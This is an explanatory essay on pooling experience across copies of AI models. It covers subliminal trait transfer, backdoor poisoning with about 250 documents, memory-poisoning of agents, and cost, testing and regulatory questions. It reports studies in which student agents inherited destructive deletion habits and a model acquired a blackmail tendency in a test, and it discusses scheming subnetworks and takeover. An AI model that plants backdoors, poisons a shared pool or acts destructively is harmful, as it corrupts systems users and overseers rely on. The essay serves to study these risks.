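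Experience from use can still reach the next version through its training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European market that covers Claude Opus 5, says the company may train on chats and coding sessions if the user has sent feedback about them or otherwise given permission. The company may also use data from its employees' work with unreleased models. Some of the training data dates from July 2026, and the model came out on 23 July, so that data was at most a few weeks old at release. The summary doesn't say whether it included any user sessions.

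OpenAI's newer models don't necessarily inherit weights from older ones. The company's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the model is not a modified or fine-tuned version of an earlier one. Anything that copies of earlier models learned at work could therefore reach GPT-6 Astra only as data.

Much of the most useful data is never used for training. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' prompts or its models' answers to them, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, though customers can choose to share this data. A hospital pharmacy or a customs broker would probably use a business product, and Patel's scenario of one model that learns every job depends on such records. The remaining pool updates every few months, mostly with data from people who agreed to take part. Neither company's documents show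 how much this adds to a model's skill.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution to continual learning. Google has built experimental networks in which some of the weights change during use. One, called Titans, has a small memory module that updates when the input is surprising. In its successor, Hope, almost all the weights change, some quickly and some slowly. The largest version of Hope trained from scratch had 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than a commercial model. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the newer work was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less".

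### The cost of personal weights

If such methods worked at full size, a company could let each customer's copy learn on the job and keep its own weights, but it would then have a very large number of different models. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel notes that merging these separately updated versions back into the main model may be harder than updating a single one. He expects somebody will solve this in time, but doesn't say how. The weight merges described earlier support his view that merging is difficult.

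Running the separate models would also be expensive. To produce each token, a computer has to read the model's weights from its memory, and it can use one reading for every conversation in progress on those weights. In simplified form,

cost per token = c + r/B

where c is the cost of the calculation, r is the cost of reading the weights, and B is the number of conversations that share the reading. With thousands of conversations, r/B becomes small. A customer with personal weights has B = 1 and pays for every reading alone.

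Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when more than 2,400 sequences share its weights at once. A single user might pay over 100 times as much for the same computation. A bank with thousands of employees and software agents could keep enough conversations going to justify its own weights, but a corner pharmacy couldn't.

This assumes that learning a customer's business means changing all the weights. Small add-ons to a frozen model, like those in *ACLArena*, would be much cheaper, and notes would be cheaper still. According to Transformer's article, such add-ons probably can't handle large changes in skill, just as sticky notes can't turn a cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

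*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* also predicts that giving every user different weights would spoil this sharing, and that learning in the weights will appear first where a developer can compute an update once and give it to many users. For anyone smaller than the bank, the affordable way to get an assistant whose weights keep learning is then to share those weights with thousands of strangers, and a ban on pooling would have to withstand that commercial pressure.

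## Errors and hidden traits that spread through a pool

When thousands of customers share a model's weights, each is exposed to whatever the model picks up from the others. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton told Patel that corruption would become a big issue for AI systems that pool knowledge. He imagined an AI that sends a copy of itself to study Indonesia and then takes in what the copy learned. That knowledge might contain viruses or hidden goals that could destroy the AI. "You can lose your mind this way," he said. He had said earlier in the interview that one would want to share knowledge across instances, so he wasn't arguing against pooling. He offered no evidence for the danger, but several experiments now bear on it.

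Patel later raised a similar problem about users in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. He asked how a company could stop users from planting a malicious inclination or a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only on a particular cue) in a model that learns from all of them. He knew of little research on keeping a model well behaved while its weights keep changing.

### A preference hidden in numbers

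A copy can also pass on a trait that nobody planted on purpose and no reader could find in its records. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with openly available models. They told one copy of a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removed any answer that contained anything other than such numbers. A second copy, the student, never saw the instruction and trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When the animal was a wolf, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers to questions about its preferences, up from 8.9% before training.

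That was the best result from several training settings, and the effect is fragile. It fell to about 20% or less when the student's opening instructions differed between training and testing, and it never appeared for dolphins. Nief and colleagues got the effect by training small add-ons to the weights, but it vanished when they trained all the weights instead. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced it by training all the weights of a small model, so it doesn't depend entirely on add-ons.

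Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo tested this more thoroughly, using models of 160 million weights. They counted a run as a success if the student favoured the animal more than every control student did, where the controls had learned from teachers with no added preference:

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
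|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Traits can therefore spread without a shared start, but a shared start usually makes a very large difference. It gave no consistent advantage in distillation of the kind DeepSeek uses to combine specialists, where a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. The teacher's probabilities for each next token, including the probability of the word "bear", carry much more information than a list of numbers does.

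### What a common start lets through

A model with two weights can show how unrelated data might carry a trait. Suppose its answer about animals depends on the first weight, and its answer about numbers depends on the sum of both. Training one copy, the teacher, to favor wolves raises its first weight by 0.2, which also raises its answer about numbers by 0.2. A second copy, the student, starts with the original weights and trains to match the teacher's answer about numbers. Both weights affect the sum equally, so training raises each by 0.1. The student's answer about animals therefore shifts toward wolves half as much as the teacher's did, even though the student trained only on numbers.

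Something similar holds for larger networks if the changes are small. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the common start, and let J(x) describe how the output for question x responds to each weight. The teacher's answer then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by δ = η Σ J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ, so

Δ · δ = η Σ |J(x)Δ|² ≥ 0

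The student's step can't point away from the teacher's change, whatever the questions were about. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind. If the student had started from other weights, its J(x) would differ and the guarantee would no longer hold.

Weight averaging also needs a common start, again because each weight must have the same function in every copy. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a test of what happens when the weights stop matching in this way. A student network learned to recognise digits through a hidden channel of this sort and got about half of them right. When the teacher trained with larger steps and drifted further from the common start, the student's accuracy fell to chance, although the teacher still classified about 95% of digits correctly. Copies that drift far enough apart to stop traits spreading this way may also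 be hard to average.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect in language models to a single direction in the network's internal signals. The instruction to love an animal pushes the teacher's signals in that direction, and training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar push. When they removed the push from the student, more than half of the acquired behaviour disappeared. Another model represents the same concept by a different direction, which would explain why transfer between models is much weaker.

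### Agents that learned to delete

A liking for wolves is harmless, and copies at work would share records of tasks, not lists of numbers. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested a case closer to a pool in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*. They trained a teacher model on 150 tasks in which the right action was to delete something. The teacher then planned safe tasks, such as reading files and generating reports, and a filter discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or anything similar. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining plans.

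On 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, this student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate varied widely across three training runs, from 8.8% to 37.8% to 59.8%. Some of the increase came from the teacher's habit of acting without investigating. A control student, whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format, chose a destructive action first 6.9% of the time.

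In a more realistic version, the agents could investigate before acting, and their commands took effect. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of its attempts, compared with 11.2% for the control and 6.4% for the original model. However, it nearly always obeyed explicit instructions not to destroy things.

These students learned only by imitation, so training without a reward doesn't protect a pool of imitators from this problem if they learn from one another's records.

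### How few bad entries it takes

Someone who wants to corrupt a pool may not need to contribute much of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on text that included documents designed to plant a backdoor, which made a model write gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. The largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In smaller fine-tuning experiments, the number of bad examples again mattered much more than their share.

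This is a problem for large pools. Suppose that one record in 100,000 is part of an attack, and that each copy contributes 100 records a day. One copy would take nearly 700 years to contribute 250 bad records, but a million copies would do it in six hours. However, the 250 documents all taught the same simple behaviour. Unrelated mistakes by different users wouldn't add up in this way, and a more complicated behaviour might need more examples.

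A shared memory can be even more vulnerable, because a copy may act on a bad note as soon as it reads it. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that a single malicious entry can influence an agent for a long time, and that agents which write and look up notes more readily are easier to exploit. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026) tested five memory systems and found all of them susceptible, though the damage varied a good deal. *SMSR* (2026), which proposes a defence, points out that when many users share a store, one user's session can affect everyone who comes later. The company can't simply close the store to new entries, because they are what make it useful.

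### Filters that remove the wrong thing

Dang and colleagues saw no improvement when they added an AI auditor to their keyword filter to read the records before training. The auditor caught all five destructive plans they used to test it, but flagged only one of the 1,200 records for removal. Student models trained on the rest were destructive 41.8% of the time on average.

Dang and colleagues suspect that the filtering itself might carry the trait. Their keyword filter removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans, so the selection of tasks that survived could have passed information to the student. This is plausible because Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed a model's stated favourite animal without a teacher, only by choosing which random numbers to leave out of training.

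Rewriting suspect records removes hidden traits better than deleting them. In Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a Gemini model trained on another Gemini model's answers picked up a tendency to blackmail people in a contrived test. Removing the prompts that seemed responsible hardly changed this tendency, but having a different model answer them did. *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* reports a similar result across model families. Training on another model's answers raised the blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 4.2% of prompts that involved role-play left the rate at 26%, while replacing their answers with another model's cut it to 8.7%.

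If a pool uses this remedy and another model rewrites the pharmacy copies' records, the new records may leave out the skill that made the originals worth sharing.

Other defences look for the trait itself. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), most of the transfer disappears if training skips the few tokens where teachers with different traits would have written different things. But an operator would need to know which other traits to compare. The same paper describes a way to identify an acquired trait from the student's weight changes, without seeing the training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tries to put the effects into words. These methods could make inspection much more useful, though a preference for an animal is easier to look for than an unknown goal.

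### The price of testing

If reading the records isn't enough, a company has to test how the merged model behaves. If a harmful action has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n is about 3/p. Dang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials for each set-up. If a model passed all 1,500, the company could rule out only rates above about 0.2%. A million copies that each made 100 such decisions a day might still take up to 200,000 harmful actions daily. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take about three million trials with no harmful action.

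The company could run those trials at the same time, but they would help only if they included the situations that bring out the trait. Random testing would almost certainly miss a backdoor's cue. Testing for a known fault in one copy may not be enough either, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) shows that a student sometimes acquires a related trait more strongly than it acquires the teacher's trait.

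Testing also takes time, which adds up over many rounds. In the earlier example, a million copies learned a skill in 42 days by pooling their experience every hour. If they had to test for a day after each round, they would need nearly three years. Testing for a day after every 24 rounds would cut this to 84 days, but an error could then spread through 24 rounds before anyone checked.

Fast automatic tests can protect known skills, but an unfamiliar bad habit may take longer to recognise, as Cursor found with Composer's needless questions.

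A company could let the pool keep learning while it tests an older version, so testing would delay only the release. But the copies can't learn how the newer version performs with customers until some customers use it. Patel expects this to pressure companies to release early. He notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for four months before releasing it in June 2026, and a rival that released sooner would gain four months of experience from deployment. He also thinks that checks before release make little sense for a model that changes every day, and suggests monthly or quarterly inspections. About 90 daily updates would go out between quarterly inspections.

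### When averaging dilutes an error

A large pool might also limit the harm from any one copy. If a company averages the weights of a thousand copies and only one has picked up a harmful change, the average contains a thousandth of that change. Unrelated errors in different copies would partly cancel. But averaging shrinks one copy's useful discovery just as much, and an operator who adds the copies' changes together to avoid this would add the harmful one at full strength.

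Averaging can also weaken good behaviour. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that safety scores on a test of toxic language fell when researchers averaged the weights of a model trained to follow instructions with those of the model it came from. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes using merging to restore safe behaviour that fine-tuning had damaged. Averaging moves a model's weights towards those of the other models, so it helps only if most of the pool is sound.

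Pooled fine-tuning gives less reliable protection. Google DeepMind mixed answers from Gemini with answers from other models in varying proportions. One trait, a tendency to doubt that the year was really 2026, grew smoothly with Gemini's share of the data, so the other models' answers did dilute it. Blackmail, however, increased even when Gemini's answers were used for only 89 of 10,000 prompts.

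Souly and colleagues' backdoors also resisted dilution with clean text, probably because that text never contained the cue, so the model never learned to respond to it differently. Further training on clean text weakened a backdoor, but only slowly.

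## Whether forbidding pooling keeps imitators within human limits

A company could avoid much of this contamination by forbidding its copies to learn from one another. If the copies are imitators, a ban might also keep their abilities close to a person's. How well that works depends partly on how reliably imitation without pooling keeps abilities near human level.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

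Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, analysed an idealised imitator that keeps learning while it works and can, at any step, ask its demonstrator what to do. It starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and some degree of belief in each. Every time the demonstrator acts, the imitator raises its belief in the models that gave that action a high probability and lowers its belief in the others. It chooses its own actions using only the most plausible models.

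For each possible action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any shortlisted model gives it. Suppose a pharmacist can either fill a prescription or phone the doctor about it. One model gives these actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives 50% and 50%. The imitator then fills the prescription with probability 50% and phones the doctor with probability 30%. The remaining 20% of the time, it asks the pharmacist. These questions become rare as the shortlisted models' probabilities converge.

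Cohen and colleagues tried this on a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients. A client leaves if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million models of the agent. In 20 runs of roughly 12,300 recommendations each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run and never lost a client.

Their theorems hold for any demonstrator on the list. Let w be the imitator's initial belief in the correct model, A the number of possible actions, and α a small number that sets how strict the shortlist is, with a smaller α letting more models in. Define

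s = A × (24/w + 12) / α³

The probability that the imitator asks for help at step t is θₜ. The expected value of θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + … is at most s, however long the imitator runs. The sum can stay finite only if its terms shrink towards zero, so requests for help must become rare. The correct model also stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/w.

Now take an event that would happen with probability p if the demonstrator acted for all of t steps. If p is very small, the chance that it happens under the imitator, with the correct model still on the shortlist, is at most about

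t² × s / (ln(1/p))³

This limit falls towards zero as p does, so whatever is unlikely enough under the demonstrator is also unlikely under the imitator.

The limit falls extremely slowly, though. Suppose there are two possible actions, the imitator initially gives the correct model a 50% probability, and α is 0.0005, which leaves a 0.1% chance that the correct model drops off the shortlist. Over 1,000 steps, the limit is below 100% only for events that the demonstrator would cause less than once in 10^428,000 tries. The travel agent's imitator did far better than this worst case, and Cohen and colleagues don't know whether the formula can be improved. The theorem is good evidence that careful imitation has no built-in tendency towards new behaviour, but its limit is too loose for calculating a pharmacy's safety margin.

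It also needs some strong assumptions. The list has to include the correct model of the demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues admit is unrealistic in many settings, and the designer has to choose α well without knowing w. The world must also respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. That assumption would fail if, for example, a customs officer checked forms more closely on learning that an AI had filled them in.

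### No demonstrator has lived a million lives

The theorem compares the imitator with what the demonstrator would do after the same history, so it allows for the demonstrator learning on the job, as people do. A single copy's history might be as long as one career, and a person with that much experience could exist. But nobody has lived through the million careers in a pool's history, so there is no human behaviour to compare the imitator's with.

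The mathematics would still work if we replaced the demonstrator with, for example, a person who consults a summary of everything the copies have seen. But the imitator would then be close to a person who can draw on a million copies' records, and such a person might be well past the individual human limit.

Pooled fine-tuning breaks the proof in another way too. The idealised imitator updates its beliefs only on steps where the demonstrator acted:

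belief in a model ∝ initial belief × product of the probabilities it gave to the demonstrator's actions

It never treats its own actions as evidence of what the demonstrator would do. Fine-tuning on the copies' attempts does exactly that.

The theorem still applies if copies pool only the answers that people give to their questions. A thousand separate imitators of the travel agent would ask about 487,000 questions in total, but if they shared the answers promptly, they might need not many more than 487. A ban on all pooling would therefore take up a lot of people's time to prevent something the theorem allows. However, sharing answers loosens the theorem's upper limit on risk, because t then counts the steps of every copy. A million copies raise the limit by a factor of a trillion if they share answers, compared with a factor of a million if they stay separate. The difference in actual risk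 could be much smaller.

### Why imitation is probably safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) make a less formal argument that doesn't depend on the idealised imitator. They point out that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation on both counts. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from people, so Cohen and Hutter think anyone who predicts such an outcome needs a very careful argument.

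Cohen and Hutter answer six such arguments, and pooling weakens two of their answers. David Krueger had suggested that "do this as well as possible" may be a simpler pattern than "do this as a person would", so a learner might pick up the wrong one. Cohen and Hutter reply that a system clever enough to take over the world could tell human planning from optimal planning. They add that a learner might confuse the two if all its examples were optimal, but that people couldn't build such a collection because they can't recognise optimal actions. Keeping only the copies' successful attempts in the pool, round after round, is a crude way to build such a collection.

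Another concern is that part of the network might have its own goals and behave well in training so that it can act on them later. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a part would have no reason to believe its choices can change the outside world, because it never observes the network affecting that world. A model trained on records of its copies' work would constantly see such effects. They also answer that training would gradually overwrite a part that does nothing but approve the imitation, which holds with or without pooling. They say this argument isn't conclusive.

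Their conclusion is about extinction, and avoiding extinction is a much lower bar than staying within human limits. They want regulators to treat imitators more lightly than systems trained to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". A company that trains its imitator on graded attempts pooled across copies moves it from the safer group into the more dangerous one.

### A million copies of one person

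Even a perfect imitator that never learns from other copies could do far more than its demonstrator. In an online discussion of imitation, Byrnes imagined a faithful imitation of a man, Joe, and asked why anyone would need a cleverer scheme than running a million copies of it at 100 times human speed and having them work together. Those copies would do 100 million years of human thinking in one calendar year.

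The other participant agreed that running many copies on separate problems for short periods would be powerful, though probably less capable than easier ways of building AI. He doubted that a copy could stay faithful for a thousand years, because no human has lived that long and it isn't clear what the right answer would be. A copy running at 100 times human speed would reach that age in ten calendar years. Long runs therefore cause the same trouble for the theorem as pooling does, and banning pooling doesn't limit them.

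In an older discussion of the same idea, a commenter objected that people are mostly harmless because none of them has much more power than the rest. A million fast copies of Joe would have a lot of power, and the real Joe's record is little evidence of how he would use it.

### Three possible bans

A ban on pooling could be more or less strict:

- **Frozen weights.** Nothing that copies do at work may change the model's weights.
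- **No shared memory.** The weights stay frozen, and copies may not read notes or records that other copies wrote.
- **No contact.** Copies also may not send one another messages while they work.

Each leaves several ways for the whole system to exceed a person:

| Way past one person | Frozen weights | No shared memory | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the work of millions of people | Open | Open | Open |
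| Many attempts and a vote | Open | Open | Open if something outside the copies counts the votes |
| Division of labour | Open | Open within one job | Open if something outside the copies divides the work |
| Notes that build up over time | Open | Closed | Closed |
| A new model trained on old records | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |

None of the bans affects what the model learned before deployment. An imitator trained on thousands of occupations already has broader skills than any one person, and the chess networks showed that imitation can also remove some of the demonstrators' mistakes.

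### A legal research service under each ban

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an imitator that it trained on the work of experienced lawyers. Without a ban on pooling, the company would retrain the imitator every weekend on what the copies had learned.

Copies with frozen weights can still write notes. If one finds that a certain judge dislikes long footnotes, the rest can know it within a minute. After a year, the service might know more about local courts than any lawyer in the country. But Byrnes's argument about frozen imitators suggests that its legal reasoning would stay near the level it reached in training. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he imagines sealing a data centre full of geniuses for the equivalent of a hundred years. He expects that human-like geniuses would develop new fields of science in that time, and that frozen language models wouldn't.

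If Byrnes is right, freezing the weights is the main limit on depth. But the distinction between notes and weights may not last. A commenter on the essay pointed to February 2026 work by Sakana AI in which a second network reads a document and instantly produces a small add-on to a model's weights. If the legal service used this on its shared notes, experience from use would change the weights without a training run, so the rule would have to cover add-ons too.

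Without shared memory, a copy's notes disappear when a client's case closes, but copies can still divide up the work on a case. Suppose a client wants to know whether any of a million court opinions contradicts their argument. A lawyer who spent half an hour on each would need 250 working years, while 10,000 copies working at the same speed would need 50 hours. The company could also get around the rule by leaving one copy running indefinitely to learn about the judge and answer other copies' questions. That copy would serve as a shared memory, so an effective ban would have to limit how long any copy may run.

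Under the no-contact rule, an ordinary program can give each copy 100 opinions and collect the ones it flags, so the search still takes 50 hours. The program can also put one question to 101 copies and take the majority answer. If each copy is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 98% of the time. But copies of one model will share some mistakes. If they all get the same fifth of the questions wrong and are each right 75% of the time on the rest, each copy is still right 60% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 80% of the time.

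Contact between copies that do legal work is also hard to prevent, because much of that work is public. A lawyer files a brief that one copy drafted, the judge quotes it in an opinion, and another copy reads the opinion the next day. To stop this, the company would have to keep its copies from reading new opinions, and nobody would pay for a legal research service that couldn't read them.

In all three versions, the service exceeds any lawyer in breadth and speed. The bans mainly limit how much deeper it gets with practice.

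### Next year's model

The following spring, the company trains a new model. It has a year of memos from 10,000 copies that worked day and night, the equivalent of nearly 44,000 working years, and it knows which clients won. If the ban applies only to changes in a model already in use, the company is allowed to train the new model on all the memos and outcomes, so pooling happens yearly instead of weekly.

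In another online discussion of this route, one participant imagined a million copies of a Claude model each gathering a week of experience, which would go into the next version's training text a month later. Byrnes replied that it makes no real difference whether developers use the records to train the next model or to fine-tune the current one. He doubted that either would work for long, because a model that trains on its own conclusions also trains on its own mistakes and becomes more confident in them. Another participant answered that experiments and human reviewers could check the conclusions first. That seems right where checks are available, as they are for a legal service that learns how each case ended. But the checks also select for what works, which is how an imitator surpasses its demonstrators.

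A stricter ban could forbid training any model on records of earlier models at work. This would close the main loophole, but some of the material would still get through, because the next model trains on the public web, which contains many briefs, articles and pieces of code that copies helped to write. The company could filter out work it recognises as its own, but it would have more trouble recognising a rival's.

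### What a ban would still achieve

Slower learning has some safety value in itself. If a model's weights are frozen, customers use the same model that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that keeps learning after release. It learns ways of attacking software from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. It also refuses fewer dangerous requests, because users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have an honest purpose. Nobody attacks the assistant, but after six months it is no longer the model that was tested for safety. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds that a model that forgets old skills as it learns new ones might also forget its safety training.

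The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a company can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful lesson from a model's weights. Notes are safer in this respect. A ban that freezes weights but allows notes would push learning into the form that people can most easily inspect and undo.

A ban would also remove one cause of sudden change. In the story of the thousand jobs, the company's model goes from one job's experience on Friday to a thousand jobs' on Monday. If experience from work can reach the weights only through a new model, the company will know in advance when such jumps will happen and can test the model before anyone relies on it. The ban would also keep errors and hidden traits from spreading through the weights between releases.

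Forbidding pooling also keeps corrections from spreading. If every copy of an AI working in pharmacies misreads an abbreviation and one copy discovers the mistake, the others will keep making it until the next release. A sensible ban would allow urgent corrections, but the AI company would then have a reason to label most of its improvements as corrections.

A ban that stopped copies from learning together but let each learn alone could also make inspection harder. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) expects that if models learn from their users, there will be at least as many models as users. He gives the example of an insurance agent whose use of a model slowly teaches it to discriminate illegally. The agent caused the change but didn't intend it and knows much less about such risks than the developer, so it isn't clear who should be liable. A pooled model exposes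 more people to each mistake, but regulators might still prefer it because they would have only one model to test and one company to hold responsible.

### Telling pooling from ordinary retraining

Developers already fine-tune their models on user feedback, purchased demonstrations, graded exercises and their own staff's work. They use the same training program whether the examples come from a hired lawyer or from 10,000 copies of the model. An inspector would therefore need records of where the examples came from, and couldn't tell by looking only at the computers.

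Existing ways of classifying updates don't settle this. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) distinguishes updates on a fixed schedule, updates that cover a fixed set of new tasks, and open-ended updates. A developer could describe the first two kinds to a regulator in advance. Weekly retraining on the legal service's records would probably count as a scheduled update, so a regulator could approve it in advance even though it is plainly pooling.

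Computing power is no better as a sign of pooling. Adding together the weight changes of a thousand copies of a trillion-weight model takes about 10^15 additions. The American state laws on advanced AI apply to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, about a hundred billion times as many. Fine-tuning on records takes more computing power than adding weight changes, but much less than training a large model from scratch.

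A limit on how far the weights may move would also be a poor safeguard. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests keeping a deployed model within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and evaluating it again if it drifts too far. This could work if the distance measures behaviour. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, learning from scores moved the weights only about 1/250 as far as learning from examples did, yet it improved the model more. A limit on weight changes would have blocked learning from examples but allowed the more effective method.

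Outsiders can't even confirm which version they are using. *Silent Updates* (2026) describes a survey of nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven that host models for others. None of them gave outsiders a way to verify that the model on sale was the one tested in the published evaluations.

An inspector could tell one copy an invented fact, such as a made-up filing rule in a small court, and ask other copies about it a few weeks later. If they knew it, that would suggest the company was pooling experience. If they didn't, that would prove little, because a company that filters its records might have removed the invented fact and kept everything useful. Logs of what went into each update, another of the Oxford group's suggestions, would be better evidence if someone independent can check them against the training system.

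### What a company would give up

A developer that stops pooling gives its rivals an advantage that may grow. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel argues that once models learn mainly from use, the best model will attract the most demanding work, learn the most from it and pull further ahead. Today a programmer can start a project with one company's model and finish it with another's. Switching away from a model that has learned a customer's business would be like dismissing an employee with months of experience and training a new one, so the developer could charge more.

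He expects companies to resist being tied to one supplier in this way, and developers to respond with discounts for customers who let the model train on their work. Developers might also refuse to sell their best models to customers who don't. A law firm that kept its cases out of the pool could end up paying more than its competitors for worse software.

Some pooling already happens on a small scale. Wilf-Townsend notes that Cursor updates Tab, its model for completing lines of code, several times a day. If a rival succeeded with this approach on a general model, a company that had voluntarily banned it would probably drop the ban. A legal ban would have to cover every developer, foreign or domestic, that sells to the same customers.

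### Periodic inspections and the state laws

Patel opposes writing safety rules into law now, because many proposals assume that training ends before release and nobody knows what the technology will look like even a year from now. If the government wants to evaluate developers, he would prefer the monthly or quarterly inspections mentioned earlier.

Parts of California's law already fit a model that keeps changing. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. They must also send the state a summary of any such assessment of their own internal use of the models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

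That matches one of Patel's intervals, but the company assesses itself instead of being inspected, and the quarterly summaries cover only internal use. For models on sale, everything depends on what counts as a substantial modification. The law lets each large developer decide this, but its published framework must explain how.

Suppose a developer must report a 5% improvement on some test of dangerous skills, and daily updates each improve the score by 0.1%. After 90 days the score is 9% higher. The developer never has to report if it compares each version with the one before, but it has to report after 49 days if it compares each version with the last one it reported on. A regulator could close this gap by requiring the second comparison, which would do more to control a pooled model than many more ambitious proposals.

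In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version of New York's law that closely follows California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) also leaves large developers to explain how they decide that a model is substantially modified. But a developer needs the state office's agreement to submit its summaries on a schedule other than every three months. In both states, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so a company whose copies do only its own research could pool their experience every hour without having to publish a report on a modified model, although it might mention this in its summaries on internal use.

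Illinois comes closest to requiring outside inspection. Its law requires an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the auditor as checking whether the developer has complied with the law and assessing its internal controls. An audit could reveal that a company ignores its own rules about updates. But it might not include testing the model, and a model that changes daily would go through 365 versions between audits.

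The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule. *Update Opacity* (2026) explains that the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one that affects people's safety or rights, takes on new duties when the system is substantially modified.

None of these laws appears to limit pooling itself. A developer that meets its reporting requirements may merge whatever its copies have learned, as often as it likes. No leading laboratory seems to have promised not to pool. The laboratories freeze their general models' weights between releases for practical reasons, and could stop freezing them once continual learning works well enough. By default, OpenAI does not train on business customers' data, which keeps a great deal of experience out of the pool, but this policy exists to protect customers' privacy, and any customer can waive it.
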